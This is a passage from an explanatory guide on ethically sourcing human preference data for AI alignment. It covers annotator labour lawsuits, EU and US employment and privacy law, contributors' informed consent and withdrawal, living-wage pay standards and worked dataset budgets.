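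Surge AI, another large vendor, faces similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that annotators sued it in a California court on 20 May 2025. They allege that Surge deliberately misclassified them and gained a "major windfall in labor costs" while they worked on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI. Clarkson Law Firm, which filed the suits against both companies, says each includes a claim for unpaid minimum wages. These are also allegations, but a buyer who leaves one vendor over its treatment of contractors may find the same practices at the next.

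### What employment law requires

California makes it difficult to treat annotators as contractors. Under its ABC test, the law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove all of the following:

- The worker is free from the company's control and direction, in practice as well as under the contract.
- The work falls outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an established independent trade or business of the same kind.

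King & Siegel argue that Scale would have struggled to show that annotation falls outside its usual business, because it sells labelled data. The same reasoning applies to most data vendors. A vendor whose main product is labels would fail California's test for classifying annotators as contractors, even if it let them choose their hours and stopped monitoring their screens. Employees in California have a right to at least the minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and reimbursement for business expenses.

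Federal law is easier for companies to satisfy. It weighs several factors to decide whether a worker depends economically on the company or runs their own business. The US Department of Labor had been investigating Scale, HireArt and Upwork for possible violations of federal wage law since at least August 2024. It dropped the investigation in May 2025, as the Trump administration relaxed enforcement on contract work, according to Gazetteer SF.

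States can still act on their own. In October 2026, California reached a $272.5 million misclassification settlement with the ride-hailing company Lyft (California Department of Industrial Relations, *California Labor Commissioner's Office announces record-setting $272.5 million settlement with Lyft*). That is nearly 22 times the size of Scale's fund, but Lyft's workforce was probably much larger too, so the totals are weak evidence of which workers got the better deal. A vendor that treats its Californian annotators as contractors now risks state action as well as private lawsuits.

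The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. It covers work done entirely online as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and it applies to platforms based outside the EU if the work is done in the EU. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, national law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. People who work through a subcontractor must get the same protection as those the platform engages directly.

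Several of the directive's rules address the complaints in the American survey. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor them and affect their pay. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons. The platform must also explain any refusal to pay. These rights apply to both contractors and employees.

An annotator in France or Poland must check national law for the details. If a country is late in passing that law, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The directive also sets no wage, so full compliance does not guarantee a living wage.

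California and EU laws do not protect annotators in Kenya and India. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, might eventually help protect them. In 2025, its annual conference decided to develop a binding convention on platform work with a supporting recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. But an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and those countries must then pass and enforce their own laws. For a developer buying data now, the purchase contract is the quickest way to give annotators in different countries the same protection.

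### Contract clauses that a buyer can check

A promise to "pay fairly" is almost impossible to enforce, since the vendor can meet it by its own definition. A useful clause names a standard, gives the buyer records to compare with it, and makes a breach visible:

| Clause | What the buyer receives | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor pays at least the local living wage over all hours worked | Pay and hours for each worker, under a code in place of a name, with training, tests and waiting included | Total pay divided by total hours is below the local living wage |
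| The vendor pays for time spent on a task even if the task expires or the buyer rejects it | A log of every task that anyone opened, matched to payments | Tasks show working time but no payment, or many recorded times stop exactly at the limit |
| The vendor pays annotators to read new instructions | The date of each revision and the hours paid for reading it | A revision appears without any extra paid time |
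| Every subcontractor accepts the same terms | A full list of subcontractors and the same records from each | Workers name an employer that is not on the list |
| The vendor explains suspensions in writing, offers an appeal to a person and pays any money owed within 14 days | A list of suspended accounts with reasons, appeals and balances | Balances remain unpaid after 14 days, or many people receive the same vague reason |
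| The buyer funds two weeks' notice if it ends a project early | The planned hours and the payroll after cancellation | Payments stop on the day of cancellation |
| Workers may discuss pay and conditions with an independent auditor | The auditor's findings, without workers' names | Workers decline to talk because of a confidentiality agreement |
| The buyer may publish the data and combined pay figures | Permission in the contract, and totals by country | The vendor withholds the totals or objects to their release |

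Suppose the living wage in one city is $20 an hour. The vendor's invoice shows that an annotator there was paid $500 for 20 hours of accepted work, or $25 an hour. The task log shows another four hours on tasks that expired and two on a qualification test, all unpaid. The annotator therefore earned $19.23 an hour over 26 hours, and the vendor owes another $20. A buyer who saw only the invoice would think the pay was well above the living wage.

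Logs will miss some working time, such as an evening spent reading guidelines in a separate document or an hour of refreshing the page in search of tasks. The auditor therefore has to ask workers about their hours and compare their answers with the records. A small survey can find a widespread problem. If a vendor underpays 5% of its workers, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor has to draw the sample from the complete payroll, including people who have left or been suspended, and not from a list of satisfied workers supplied by the vendor.

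A confidentiality agreement can protect details of an unreleased model and still let annotators discuss their hours and wages. One worker in the CWA survey complained that such agreements make it hard to describe the job to future employers. The contract can list what is confidential and state that pay, hours, safety and a general description of the work are not.

The contract also has to specify what happens after a breach. If the buyer's only option is to cancel, workers who report underpayment will lose their jobs. It is better for the buyer to withhold part of the fee, perhaps 10%, until the auditor has reported. The vendor then receives the withheld amount only after paying workers what they are owed. The buyer can still cancel if the vendor refuses or underpays workers again.

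Lawyers for the buyer may object that such clauses create a new legal risk. In American law, control over pay is one of the factors that can make a client a joint employer, and so liable for the vendor's violations. A developer that sets a pay floor and inspects payroll would have more control than one that only buys finished data. This also means that a client can reduce its liability by knowing less about the workers. A developer could limit the risk by setting a minimum and leaving hiring, supervision and individual rates to the vendor. If it publicly claims to use fairly paid data, it needs payroll records to support the claim, even with the legal risk.

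Small buyers have less leverage to demand these terms because vendors can choose among customers. They could start with clauses that cost the vendor little, such as a list of subcontractors and access for an auditor, and offer to pay for the extra administration. They could also adopt the same standard contract as other small buyers, so that a vendor sets up the records only once. The largest laboratories already have enough leverage. If even two or three of Mercor's main customers required hourly records, the company would have a strong reason to keep them for everyone.

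## Obtaining consent that is informed, free and can be withdrawn

A buyer can secure contributors' wages through its contract with the vendor, but not their consent. Each contributor has to give consent personally, knowing what will happen to their work, free to refuse, and with some way to withdraw it later.

### What contributors need to know

People can agree only to uses they know about. For alignment data, a contributor needs to know:

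- Who the client is, or what kind of organisation it is if the name has to stay secret.
- What the client wants the model to do. A copywriter may be happy to correct a chatbot's arithmetic but not to teach it copywriting.
- Whether strangers will be able to read the contributor's words, and under what licence.
- Whether the vendor can sell the same work to other clients.
- Whether the client will use the work for later models, and whether it will ask again first.
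- What software will record during the work, who can see the recordings and how long the company keeps them.

The PRISM dataset is a good example, partly because Kirk and colleagues published the whole consent form. Participants read it before they started. It described both stages of the task, estimated the time needed at 55 to 65 minutes, named the researchers in charge and invited questions. The researchers warned participants that the chatbots might produce biased, inaccurate or harmful language, and compared the risk with that of using ChatGPT.

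Participants could stop at any time by closing the browser, and they kept the pay for any stage they had finished. They could choose "Prefer not to say" for questions about their background. After submitting their data, they had 14 days to withdraw it by email. Anyone with a complaint could take it to the researchers, who promised to acknowledge it within 10 working days, and then to a university ethics committee.

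The form's main weakness was that it didn't mention model training, even though the dataset's terms let anyone use the data to develop AI systems. The participants' writing is licensed for commercial use but the chatbots' answers are not, so the companies behind the chatbots kept more control over their models' text than the participants kept over their own.

The researchers also promised not to disclose anyone's identity, but they acknowledge in the paper that someone might still work out who a participant is. The conversations cover subjects such as abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships. The researchers read all 167 participant-written texts that software had flagged as possibly containing personal details and found none, but an account of a quarrel at work could still identify its author when combined with the person's age, religion and country. The consent form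 was good, but it would have been considerably better with a sentence about this risk and another about commercial training.

### When workers know only "the client"

Commercial projects often reveal much less. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. 科技迷M (2026) republished it in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of the work. Mercor offered her a job on condition that she sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software, and she signed immediately.

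Katya joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, she had to sign the contract and join an introductory call 45 minutes later.

Dzieza reports that such secrecy is normal in the industry. Projects have code names, and workers who discover the client's identity may not tell anyone, including their colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, people may say only that they provide expertise in a certain field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. Some workers are so worried about breaking these rules that they invent code names for the code names, such as "Poe" for a project called Raven, to use in public forums. Another worker marked, to the millisecond, when people in recordings started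 and stopped talking. He did not know the purpose of this work but guessed that it would help a chatbot hold a natural conversation.

Clients have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A laboratory preparing a legal product does not want its competitors to hear about it from the lawyers it recruits. But workers can make an informed decision without knowing the details of the product. They may still need to know who the client is, because they might be willing to help some clients and refuse others on principle. Scale AI's customers include Meta, OpenAI, Google and the US government, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), a statement by an Austrian privacy organisation.

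A vendor could respect that refusal without naming its clients by asking workers in advance which clients and purposes they object to, such as military work or the automation of their own profession, and not assigning them those projects. It could then name the client once the product is public. Workers would have less than full information, but this approach covers the facts most likely to change their decision. Telling them only that a client exists does not meet the standard for informed consent, however well the work pays.

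### Whether consent is free when people need the money

*Platform Extractivism* (2026), by Yale sociologist Julián Posada, follows Venezuelans who became some of the AI industry's most important data workers while their country's economy was collapsing. Posada argues that the platforms profit from economic crisis and insecure work. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada recalls that the research began when a colleague found a surprising amount of traffic from Venezuela to data-work websites.

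The argument casts doubt on consent as well as wages, because people who have lost their other options will accept terms they would otherwise have refused. A platform can therefore collect more signed consent forms as conditions in the country get worse.

Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation that supports Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, described a case in which a worker unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without guidance or informed consent. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) reports this from Zach Robertson, a doctoral student who studied the industry. Robertson says some annotators depend on this income and don't feel able to turn down such a task, because it may be the best-paid one available. The account is second-hand and does not identify the client, but it suggests that a warning would have solved only part of the problem,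 because the worker might not have been able to afford to refuse.

People in rich countries face similar pressure. Katya was short of money and urgently needed housing. Longreads (2026) introduces an article by Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter who turned to AI training to pay the rent. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired and dismissed her across seven projects.

Defenders of paid data work can reply that most people work because they need money, and their employment contracts are still valid. If need alone made consent invalid, only people with savings could consent to a job, and a developer trying to be ethical would have to turn away those who would benefit most from good pay. On this view, the remedy is better wages and real alternatives. Robertson, a doctoral student who tried annotation out of curiosity, earned $100 an hour writing difficult questions for OpenAI. Robertson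 could stop at any time, but the worker on Mechanical Turk perhaps could not.

The defenders are right about alternatives but only partly right about pay. A living wage helps, because people who can save a little can afford to turn down work. But when a vendor pays far more than any other local employer, workers lose more income by refusing its terms, so the high wage can put more pressure on them to accept screen recording or disturbing images.

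Whether consent is free therefore depends on what contributors lose by refusing a particular condition. A vendor can reduce that loss to almost nothing by offering another task at the same hourly rate. Robertson's group similarly recommends telling workers about the nature of an assignment at the start and letting them move to a less toxic project. Developers can also pay contributors the same whether or not they agree to public release, and use the work of those who decline only for training.

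### What vendors collect about the contributors

Vendors also hold a lot of information about their workers. In March 2026, an attacker used malware hidden in LiteLLM, a widely used software tool, to get into Mercor's systems. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that the intruder had access between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. Mercor emailed its contractors about the breach in early April and sent the results of its investigation on 25 June.

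Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by 22 April, according to Bindley (2026) in the Wall Street Journal report *Workers Sue $10 Billion AI Startup for Collecting and Exposing Personal Data*. One alleges that the breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Another alleges that the attacker took about four terabytes of data. Hausfeld, the law firm that filed that suit, says on its page *Mercor Data Breach* that the data included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data, background checks, bank details and screenshots of contractors' own computers.

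Contractors cannot consent on behalf of their other employers, whose documents may be open when the monitoring software takes a screenshot. Contractors are suing Mercor for exposing their other employers' information as well as their own, according to longer extracts from Bindley's report in Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like*. David Bevvino-Berv, a plaintiff who once worked at Goldman Sachs, alleges that the software captured his use of his bank account, health-insurance portals and about 240 other applications. He also alleges that nobody clearly told him it would record anything beyond his work for Mercor.

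Material from other employers may also have entered the training data. Another plaintiff, Thitipun Srinarmwong, alleges that project managers and reviewers encouraged workers to use real data from their firms, as long as they redacted or slightly changed the source. According to the suit, when Srinarmwong wrote to protect confidential information, reviewers criticised the work as too short and vague. If this is true, the dataset-level claim fails for that material even if every contractor gave full consent, because the firms and the people described in their files did not.

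Mercor strongly disputes the claims in the lawsuits and calls them speculative. The breach is undisputed, and it shows why a vendor should collect less data. A vendor can set its software to record only the window that contains the task, and delete the images after a few days. It can also ask contractors for separate permission before using their job interviews to train a model. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor of using interviews this way without permission.

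### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is not free if a person would suffer for refusing or withdrawing it. People can withdraw consent at any time, and the company must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it.

These rules make consent a difficult legal basis for handling workers' data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers it problematic in most employment, because employees can rarely refuse an employer freely. The preamble to the Platform Work Directive applies the same reasoning to people who work through platforms, including freelancers, and concludes that platforms should not rely on their consent. Companies therefore usually choose another basis, which gives workers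 different rights:

| Legal basis | Typical use | What the contributor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Optional publication of a voice recording | Withdraw at any time, after which the company must stop |
| Contract | Bank details for paying wages | End the contract, but not object while it needs the data |
| Legal obligation | Tax records | Little until the required period ends |
| Legitimate interests | Fraud checks and screen monitoring | Object, after which the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons |

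Scale's case shows how a company can describe its practices as consensual while relying on a legal basis other than consent. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five GDPR complaints over Scale's Outlier platform, alleging invasive tracking and forced biometric checks. Scale responded that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). But Scale had stated in a notice dated two months earlier that it relies on legitimate interests, rather than GDPR consent, for screen monitoring.

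*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes that notice. On monitored projects, Scale captures the screen about once a minute, and the images can include other tabs, private notifications and information about third parties. Scale deletes most of the images after seven days. Workers who refuse cannot start or continue paid sessions on those projects, though they can still take unmonitored work. This gives them a real choice only if there is enough unmonitored work at similar pay. Regulators have not yet decided whether Scale broke the law.

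The legal basis for processing personal data is therefore separate from consent to the use of one's work. A developer can lawfully process a contributor's bank details under a contract and still ask whether the person agrees to publication. British universities usually rely on the public interest in research as their legal basis and ask participants for consent for ethical reasons. This may explain PRISM's 14-day limit on withdrawal, which would be hard to defend if the legal basis were GDPR consent.

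### Withdrawal before release, after release and after training

Before release, the builder can delete a contributor's records if it can find them. It can give each contributor a random code when they submit their work, which avoids the problem that WildChat's anonymous users face. The builder can then remove the matching records for anyone who presents the code, without needing to keep names.

Kirk and colleagues offer more than PRISM's form promised by letting people ask for removal after release, and they commit to acting within 30 days of verifying the person's identity. But they also commit to making no updates after the initial release, which is hard to reconcile with removing entries. The Creative Commons licence on participants' writing is also irrevocable, so under copyright law anyone who already has a copy may keep using and sharing it.

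After training, a contributor's rating survives in the models only as small changes to their behaviour, so there is no record to delete. Suppose that 2% of PRISM's 1,500 participants withdraw six months after release, when a developer has already trained on the data. At the average rate, these 30 people account for about 160 of the 8,011 conversations and 1,370 of the 68,371 rated answers. A workable procedure would be:

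1. The builder deletes their survey answers, conversations and ratings from its working files at once, and from its backups as those expire.
2. It publishes version 1.1 with the remaining 7,850 or so conversations, takes down version 1.0 and asks known users to switch.
3. The developer trains its next reward model and assistant on version 1.1.
4. It retires the old assistant by a date given in the consent form, such as a year after the withdrawal.

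Removing withdrawn conversations from a new version of the dataset can draw attention to what a contributor wanted to hide, because anyone who kept version 1.0 can compare the files and find what was removed. The builder can reduce this risk by combining withdrawals with routine corrections, so that a missing record does not prove that its author withdrew.

Losing a random 2% of the data would barely affect training, and would widen the statistical uncertainty of an average by about 1%. Concentrated withdrawals matter more. If the 30 people who withdrew all lived in South Africa, PRISM would lose 35% of its participants there. About 20 people made 80% of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so losing one of them would remove about 4% of the dataset on average. In a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference, which keeps three ratings for each comparison, losing 2% of annotators would leave about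 6% of comparisons missing at least one rating, if everyone had contributed equally.

A contributor who withdraws consent may not want to wait for the next model. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The only certain method is to go back to a version from before the data was used and retrain without it. Alignment data enters after pretraining, so a developer that kept the pretrained model can repeat only the later stages. This costs far less than starting over, but a developer that trains ten specialised teacher models and merges them will not want to repeat those stages for every withdrawal request.

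Faster methods adjust the finished model until it stops reproducing the unwanted material. They do not reliably erase it, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten text by briefly training the adjusted models on related material. Successful removal is hard even to define for preference comparisons, because a single rating gives the model no text to reproduce, and a model that had never learned from it would behave almost identically. A model trained on the rating may also have written synthetic data for later models, which would carry traces of the rating into models that never used the dataset.

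A developer's duty to remove data when someone withdraws consent should depend on how it got the data. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, so a developer can reasonably wait and leave the data out of its next model if the consent form explained this limit in advance. A developer that never had permission has a much weaker case for waiting. In an article on an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, Fortune (2024) reports that AI companies may struggle to comply with the law if they trained their models on illegally collected personal data.

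### Telling a real consent form from a formality

| Part of the form | A workable version | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Client and purpose | Names them, or lets contributors exclude types of client and work | Mentions only "partners" and "improving AI" |
| Choices | Separates training, publication and resale, with the same pay for any answer | Has one box for everything |
| Time to decide | Allows at least a day and pays for the reading time | Demands a signature within the hour |
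| Monitoring | Includes a sample screenshot, a list of who sees the images and a deletion date | Requires installation before explaining what the software records |
| Other people's material | Forbids it, and reviewers reject tasks that contain it | Forbids it, but reviewers mark down people who leave it out |
| Later uses | Ends after a stated period or model, after which the developer asks again | Covers any purpose forever |
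| Withdrawal | Explains the procedure and its limits at each stage, and lets people keep their pay | Promises deletion "at any time" but gives no procedure |
| Complaints | Gives a contact outside the vendor | Sends people to the manager who assigns their work |

A builder can test the consent form before using it by paying 20 contributors to read a draft and explain in their own words who will receive their work and what they would lose by refusing. If several of them cannot, the builder needs to rewrite the form. Once the project is running, the builder should count how many people decline each optional use. If several thousand people see a choice about publishing their writing and nobody declines, they probably either lose something by refusing or are not reading the form.

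## Setting fair pay and working out the budget

Contributors can consent to work that pays too little to live on. To set a fair rate, a dataset builder needs to know the living wage where each contributor lives and how many hours the work takes. These two figures also largely determine what the dataset costs.

### Finding the living wage

Partnership on AI, an American non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups, uses "data enrichment" to mean work such as labelling data and reviewing AI output. Under its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines*, builders should pay at least the living wage for each worker's location, using the figure for the city or state if they know it.

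DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, worked with Partnership on AI to turn the guidelines into company policy. Researchers who want to commission labels must apply to reviewers from several teams, including ethics, legal and security. According to Partnership on AI, they can request exceptions to some guidelines with a strong justification, but never to the living wage. A shared spreadsheet lists living wages for the locations they use most, with a source for each. DeepMind also bans mass rejections without reason, and uses vendors only in regions where workers receive cash instead of gift cards or vouchers. Students labelled data for *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) in return for course credits, which would not count as pay under that rule.

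DeepMind found the policy hard to apply on platforms that report only a worker's country. Its researchers use the national average there, which can underpay people in expensive cities. A builder could ask contributors for their region, or pay everyone in a country the highest local figure. Some platforms also make it hard to set different wages within one project. The PRISM team ran a separate study for almost every country, which would also let a builder set a different wage in each.

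The Anker method estimates a living wage from local living costs. Researchers add up the cost of a decent diet, housing and other essentials for a typical local family, add a small margin for emergencies, and divide the total by the number of full-time earners in such a family. Suppose the essentials cost $2,000 a month. A 5% margin brings the total to $2,100, and dividing by 1.75 earners gives $1,200 each, or $7.50 an hour for 160 hours' work. Any taxes are then added to this wage.

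Living wage estimates for richer countries are much higher. The American average in 2022 was $25.02 an hour for each of two working parents with two children, according to the Living Wage Calculator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In October 2025, Britain's Living Wage Foundation set its rates at £13.45 an hour, or £14.80 in London. The £9 an hour that Prolific recommends is a third below the lower rate.

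All these figures assume full-time work. The American data workers in the CWA survey were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, so even a living hourly wage would have given a typical respondent less than three-quarters of a full-time income. Independent contractors in the United States also pay the employer's share of payroll tax, about 7.65%, and usually get no paid holidays, so they need a higher rate than employees to be equally well off.

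### Hourly pay, piece rates and unpaid time

An annotator who gets $25 an hour for 20 hours but works another six unpaid effectively earns $19.23 an hour. The builder could fix this by paying for all 26 hours, which costs $650, or by raising the rate for the 20 hours to $32.50. Paying for every hour is safer, because at the higher rate someone who worked ten unpaid hours would still average only $21.67.

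Many projects pay by the task. Partnership on AI recommends timing a small pilot first, including the minutes people spend on instructions, training and checking their work. The builder then divides the hourly living wage by the number of tasks a person can finish in an hour. If the wage is $25 and each task takes six minutes, the rate is $2.50 a task.

Average hourly pay can hide a lot of underpayment. At $2.50 a task, a careful annotator who takes nine minutes earns $16.67 an hour, while one who rushes through it in four earns $37.50. A builder can base the task rate on the slower workers in the pilot, but it also has to keep timing the work, as the guidelines recommend, because tasks may get harder.

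Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, and Anthropic found that it made it easier to encourage high-quality conversations. But clients who pay by the hour want to know that people are working, which is one reason vendors install monitoring software. A workable compromise is a piece rate with a guaranteed hourly minimum. The task page records how long it is open and active, and the vendor tops up the pay of anyone who earns less than the minimum. This requires no screenshots, but workers need a way to add time they spent on the task outside the page.

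### The same work in different countries

A pay standard based on the local living wage allows very different pay for the same work. The programmers who judged answers for HelpSteer3-Preference lived mainly in the United States, India and Egypt. A vendor could pay the Americans several times as much as the Egyptians and still follow Partnership on AI's guidelines.

The case for equal pay is that the client gets the same judgment from contributors in every country. If the client pays an Egyptian contributor less, it keeps the difference and has a reason to send work wherever people have the fewest other job options, as happened in Venezuela.

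Defenders of local rates reply that $25 buys far more in Cairo than in San Francisco, so equal pay in dollars does not produce equal living standards. A rate several times a teacher's salary could draw teachers out of schools and makes unpleasant conditions harder to refuse. Clients might also stop recruiting in poorer countries if hiring there saved them no money. This risk is smaller when a client needs Arabic speakers or people who know Egyptian law.

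The fair pay standard requires only the local living wage, but paying everyone on a project the same rate would be better where the client can afford it, because it removes the financial incentive to seek out workers in poorer places. Suppose 60% of a project's hours come from places where the living wage is $25 an hour and 40% from places where it is $8. Paying local living wages would average $18.20 an hour, so paying everyone $25 would raise the wage bill by 37%.

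### What platforms advertise

Platforms now advertise rates well above most living wages. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, from 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. The medians for different kinds of work vary widely:

| Kind of work | Median advertised hourly rate | Roles covered |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and AI safety | $90 | Open to US residents |
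| Mathematics and science | $90 | Open to US residents |
| Programming | $60 | All countries |
| Robotics data | $14 | All countries |

Pay also depends on the platform. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times as much as the worst for the same kind of work, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. For red-teaming, the median is $150 at AfterQuery and $50 at Mercor. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertises $300 and Volga Partners $24. Including roles in all countries widens the gap in that category to 25 times, partly because the platforms recruit in different places. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects seniority, since the category covers both surgeons and bookkeepers.

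Individual adverts offer both higher and lower rates. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. AITraining.jobs' listing *AI Video Evaluator* offers $12 to $15.

These are advertised rates, which can differ from what workers earn. An advert for $90 an hour may lead to two hours of work after an unpaid test. A median of advertised rates also gives a post for one specialist as much weight as a post for hundreds of general annotators. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) discloses that the site may earn commission when people sign up through its links, and 54 of the 350 programming roles it lists state no hourly rate. Workers in the 2025 CWA survey reported a median wage of $15. They were a small group and many did simpler work, but the gap between their pay and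 the advertised rates is a good reason to ask vendors for payroll records.

### The price of one judgment

Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more, and it can rise above $10 per prompt. Differences in working time could explain this range. At $25 an hour, three minutes of work costs $1.25 in wages and 24 minutes costs $10.

Simple labels are much cheaper. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators on Prolific labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech for a total of $416, or about eight cents each. They were paid £9 an hour and worked 26 hours in total, or 19 seconds per comment. Nobody can read and compare two long answers that quickly, so this kind of study is a poor guide to the cost of alignment data.

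Cheaper labels can also be less accurate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and local students cost $68.75, but the students were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

AI feedback often costs less than a cent, as Lambert estimates, but the price varies widely. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label, depending on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with £0.41 for labels from three crowdworkers. A model that researchers ran themselves would cost at most a quarter of a cent. None of the AI prices includes payment to the people whose writing trained the models.

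In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data by training three small open models on datasets of equal cost. They priced a human comparison at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one or two cents, including the conversation. For helpfulness, synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off, while human comparisons from HelpSteer3 brought almost no improvement at those budgets. With 10,000 human comparisons, costing $13,000, two of the three models beat the best result from synthetic data. For summaries, human data did not catch up with synthetic data at any budget tested.

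One limit of the experiment is that another AI model judged the results, though it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The $1.30 figure, which comes from crowdworkers' wages on an Anthropic red-teaming project in 2022, is also low for fair pay. At $25 an hour, wages for 10,000 usable comparisons, each judged by one person, would cost about $36,000. This assumes that each judgment takes six minutes, that paying for time that usually goes unpaid adds 15%, and that a fifth of the data is discarded. Fair pay makes human data even less competitive for a small team that only wants a decent assistant. Lambert likewise advises beginners to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data later.

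### A worked budget

A builder can estimate the cost of a dataset with one formula:

cost = comparisons × judges each × hours per judgment × wage × (1 + unpaid time now paid) × (1 + overhead) ÷ share kept

The values below are assumptions for a dataset about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference:

| Input | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons kept | 40,000 | HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 |
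| Judges each | 3 | It keeps three ratings per comparison |
| Time per judgment | 0.1 hour | Six minutes to read, decide and write a short reason |
| Wage | $25 an hour | Close to the American average living wage in 2022 |
| Unpaid time now paid | 15% | Half the proportion in the example of 20 paid and six unpaid hours |
| Overhead | 50% | Prolific's fee was a third of wages in the hate-speech study, and reviewers and managers cost extra |
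| Share kept | 80% | The builder discards one comparison in five |

Judging 40,000 comparisons three times each takes 12,000 hours and costs $300,000 at $25 an hour. Paying for training and waiting time brings this to $345,000, and overhead brings it to $517,500. To keep 40,000 comparisons, the builder has to collect 50,000 and pay for all of them, which raises the total to $646,875. That is about $16 per comparison kept, or $5.39 per judgment, and contributors receive two-thirds of it.

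Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Change | Total | Per comparison kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | $647,000 | $16 |
| Wage of $15 | $388,000 | $10 |
| Wage of $50 | $1,294,000 | $32 |
| Three minutes per judgment | $323,000 | $8 |
| Fifteen minutes per judgment | $1,617,000 | $40 |
| One judge | $216,000 | $5 |
| Five judges | $1,078,000 | $27 |

Time per judgment is the least certain input to the budget. A typical HelpSteer3 task has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which take more than four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. An estimate of six minutes leaves less than two to decide and write a reason, and no time to look anything up, so it may be too short, especially for programming. Doubling the time doubles the cost, so a builder needs a timed pilot before it can trust any budget. Hiring specialists at $90 an hour, with 15 minutes per judgment, would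 raise the cost of the same dataset to $5.8 million.

Lambert puts a smaller vendor contract at $500,000, which under the original assumptions would buy about 31,000 comparisons with three judges each. Fairly paid work can therefore be done within the range of prices that buyers already accept.

The $647,000 budget supports only the label-level claim. The dataset-level claim also requires paying contributors to write the prompts. If each prompt takes five minutes to write and the other assumptions stay the same, 40,000 prompts cost about $180,000, which brings the total to roughly $827,000.

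A dataset the size of Llama 2's, with 1.4 million comparisons and one judge each, would cost about $7.5 million. New prompts for all of them would add $6.3 million.

### Who can afford it

A frontier developer can easily pay $7.5 million for a dataset. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is about $49 million a day, so $7.5 million is less than four hours of spending. Each new model needs fresh comparisons, but ten such datasets a year would cost only about 0.4% of what Anthropic would spend on computing and infrastructure at that rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion.

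Developers already spend heavily on other training material. Epoch AI cites a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks and receive scores.

For a university, $647,000 is a large sum, enough to employ several researchers for years. The hate-speech study's $416 would pay for about 26 comparisons at $16 each, which is too few for a general preference dataset.

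A university group could spend much less by sending people only the hard comparisons. If AI judges handled 93% of the 40,000, people would judge 2,800. Hard comparisons take longer, so if three people judged each one and spent 12 minutes per judgment, the human work would cost about $91,000. AI labels for the rest, at a cent each, would add a few hundred dollars. A well-funded group might be able to afford this, and could release the resulting dataset for others to use.

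The wage increase makes up a large part of a fair dataset's cost, but it is small for a big company. If a vendor pays $15 an hour and nothing for training or waiting, the 40,000 comparisons cost $337,500. Paying $25 for every hour worked nearly doubles this to $647,000. The $309,000 increase assumes that overhead rises with wages, as a platform's percentage fee does. If overhead stayed fixed, the increase would be $206,000. For the dataset of 1.4 million comparisons, fair pay would add between $2.4 million and $3.6 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in two hours.

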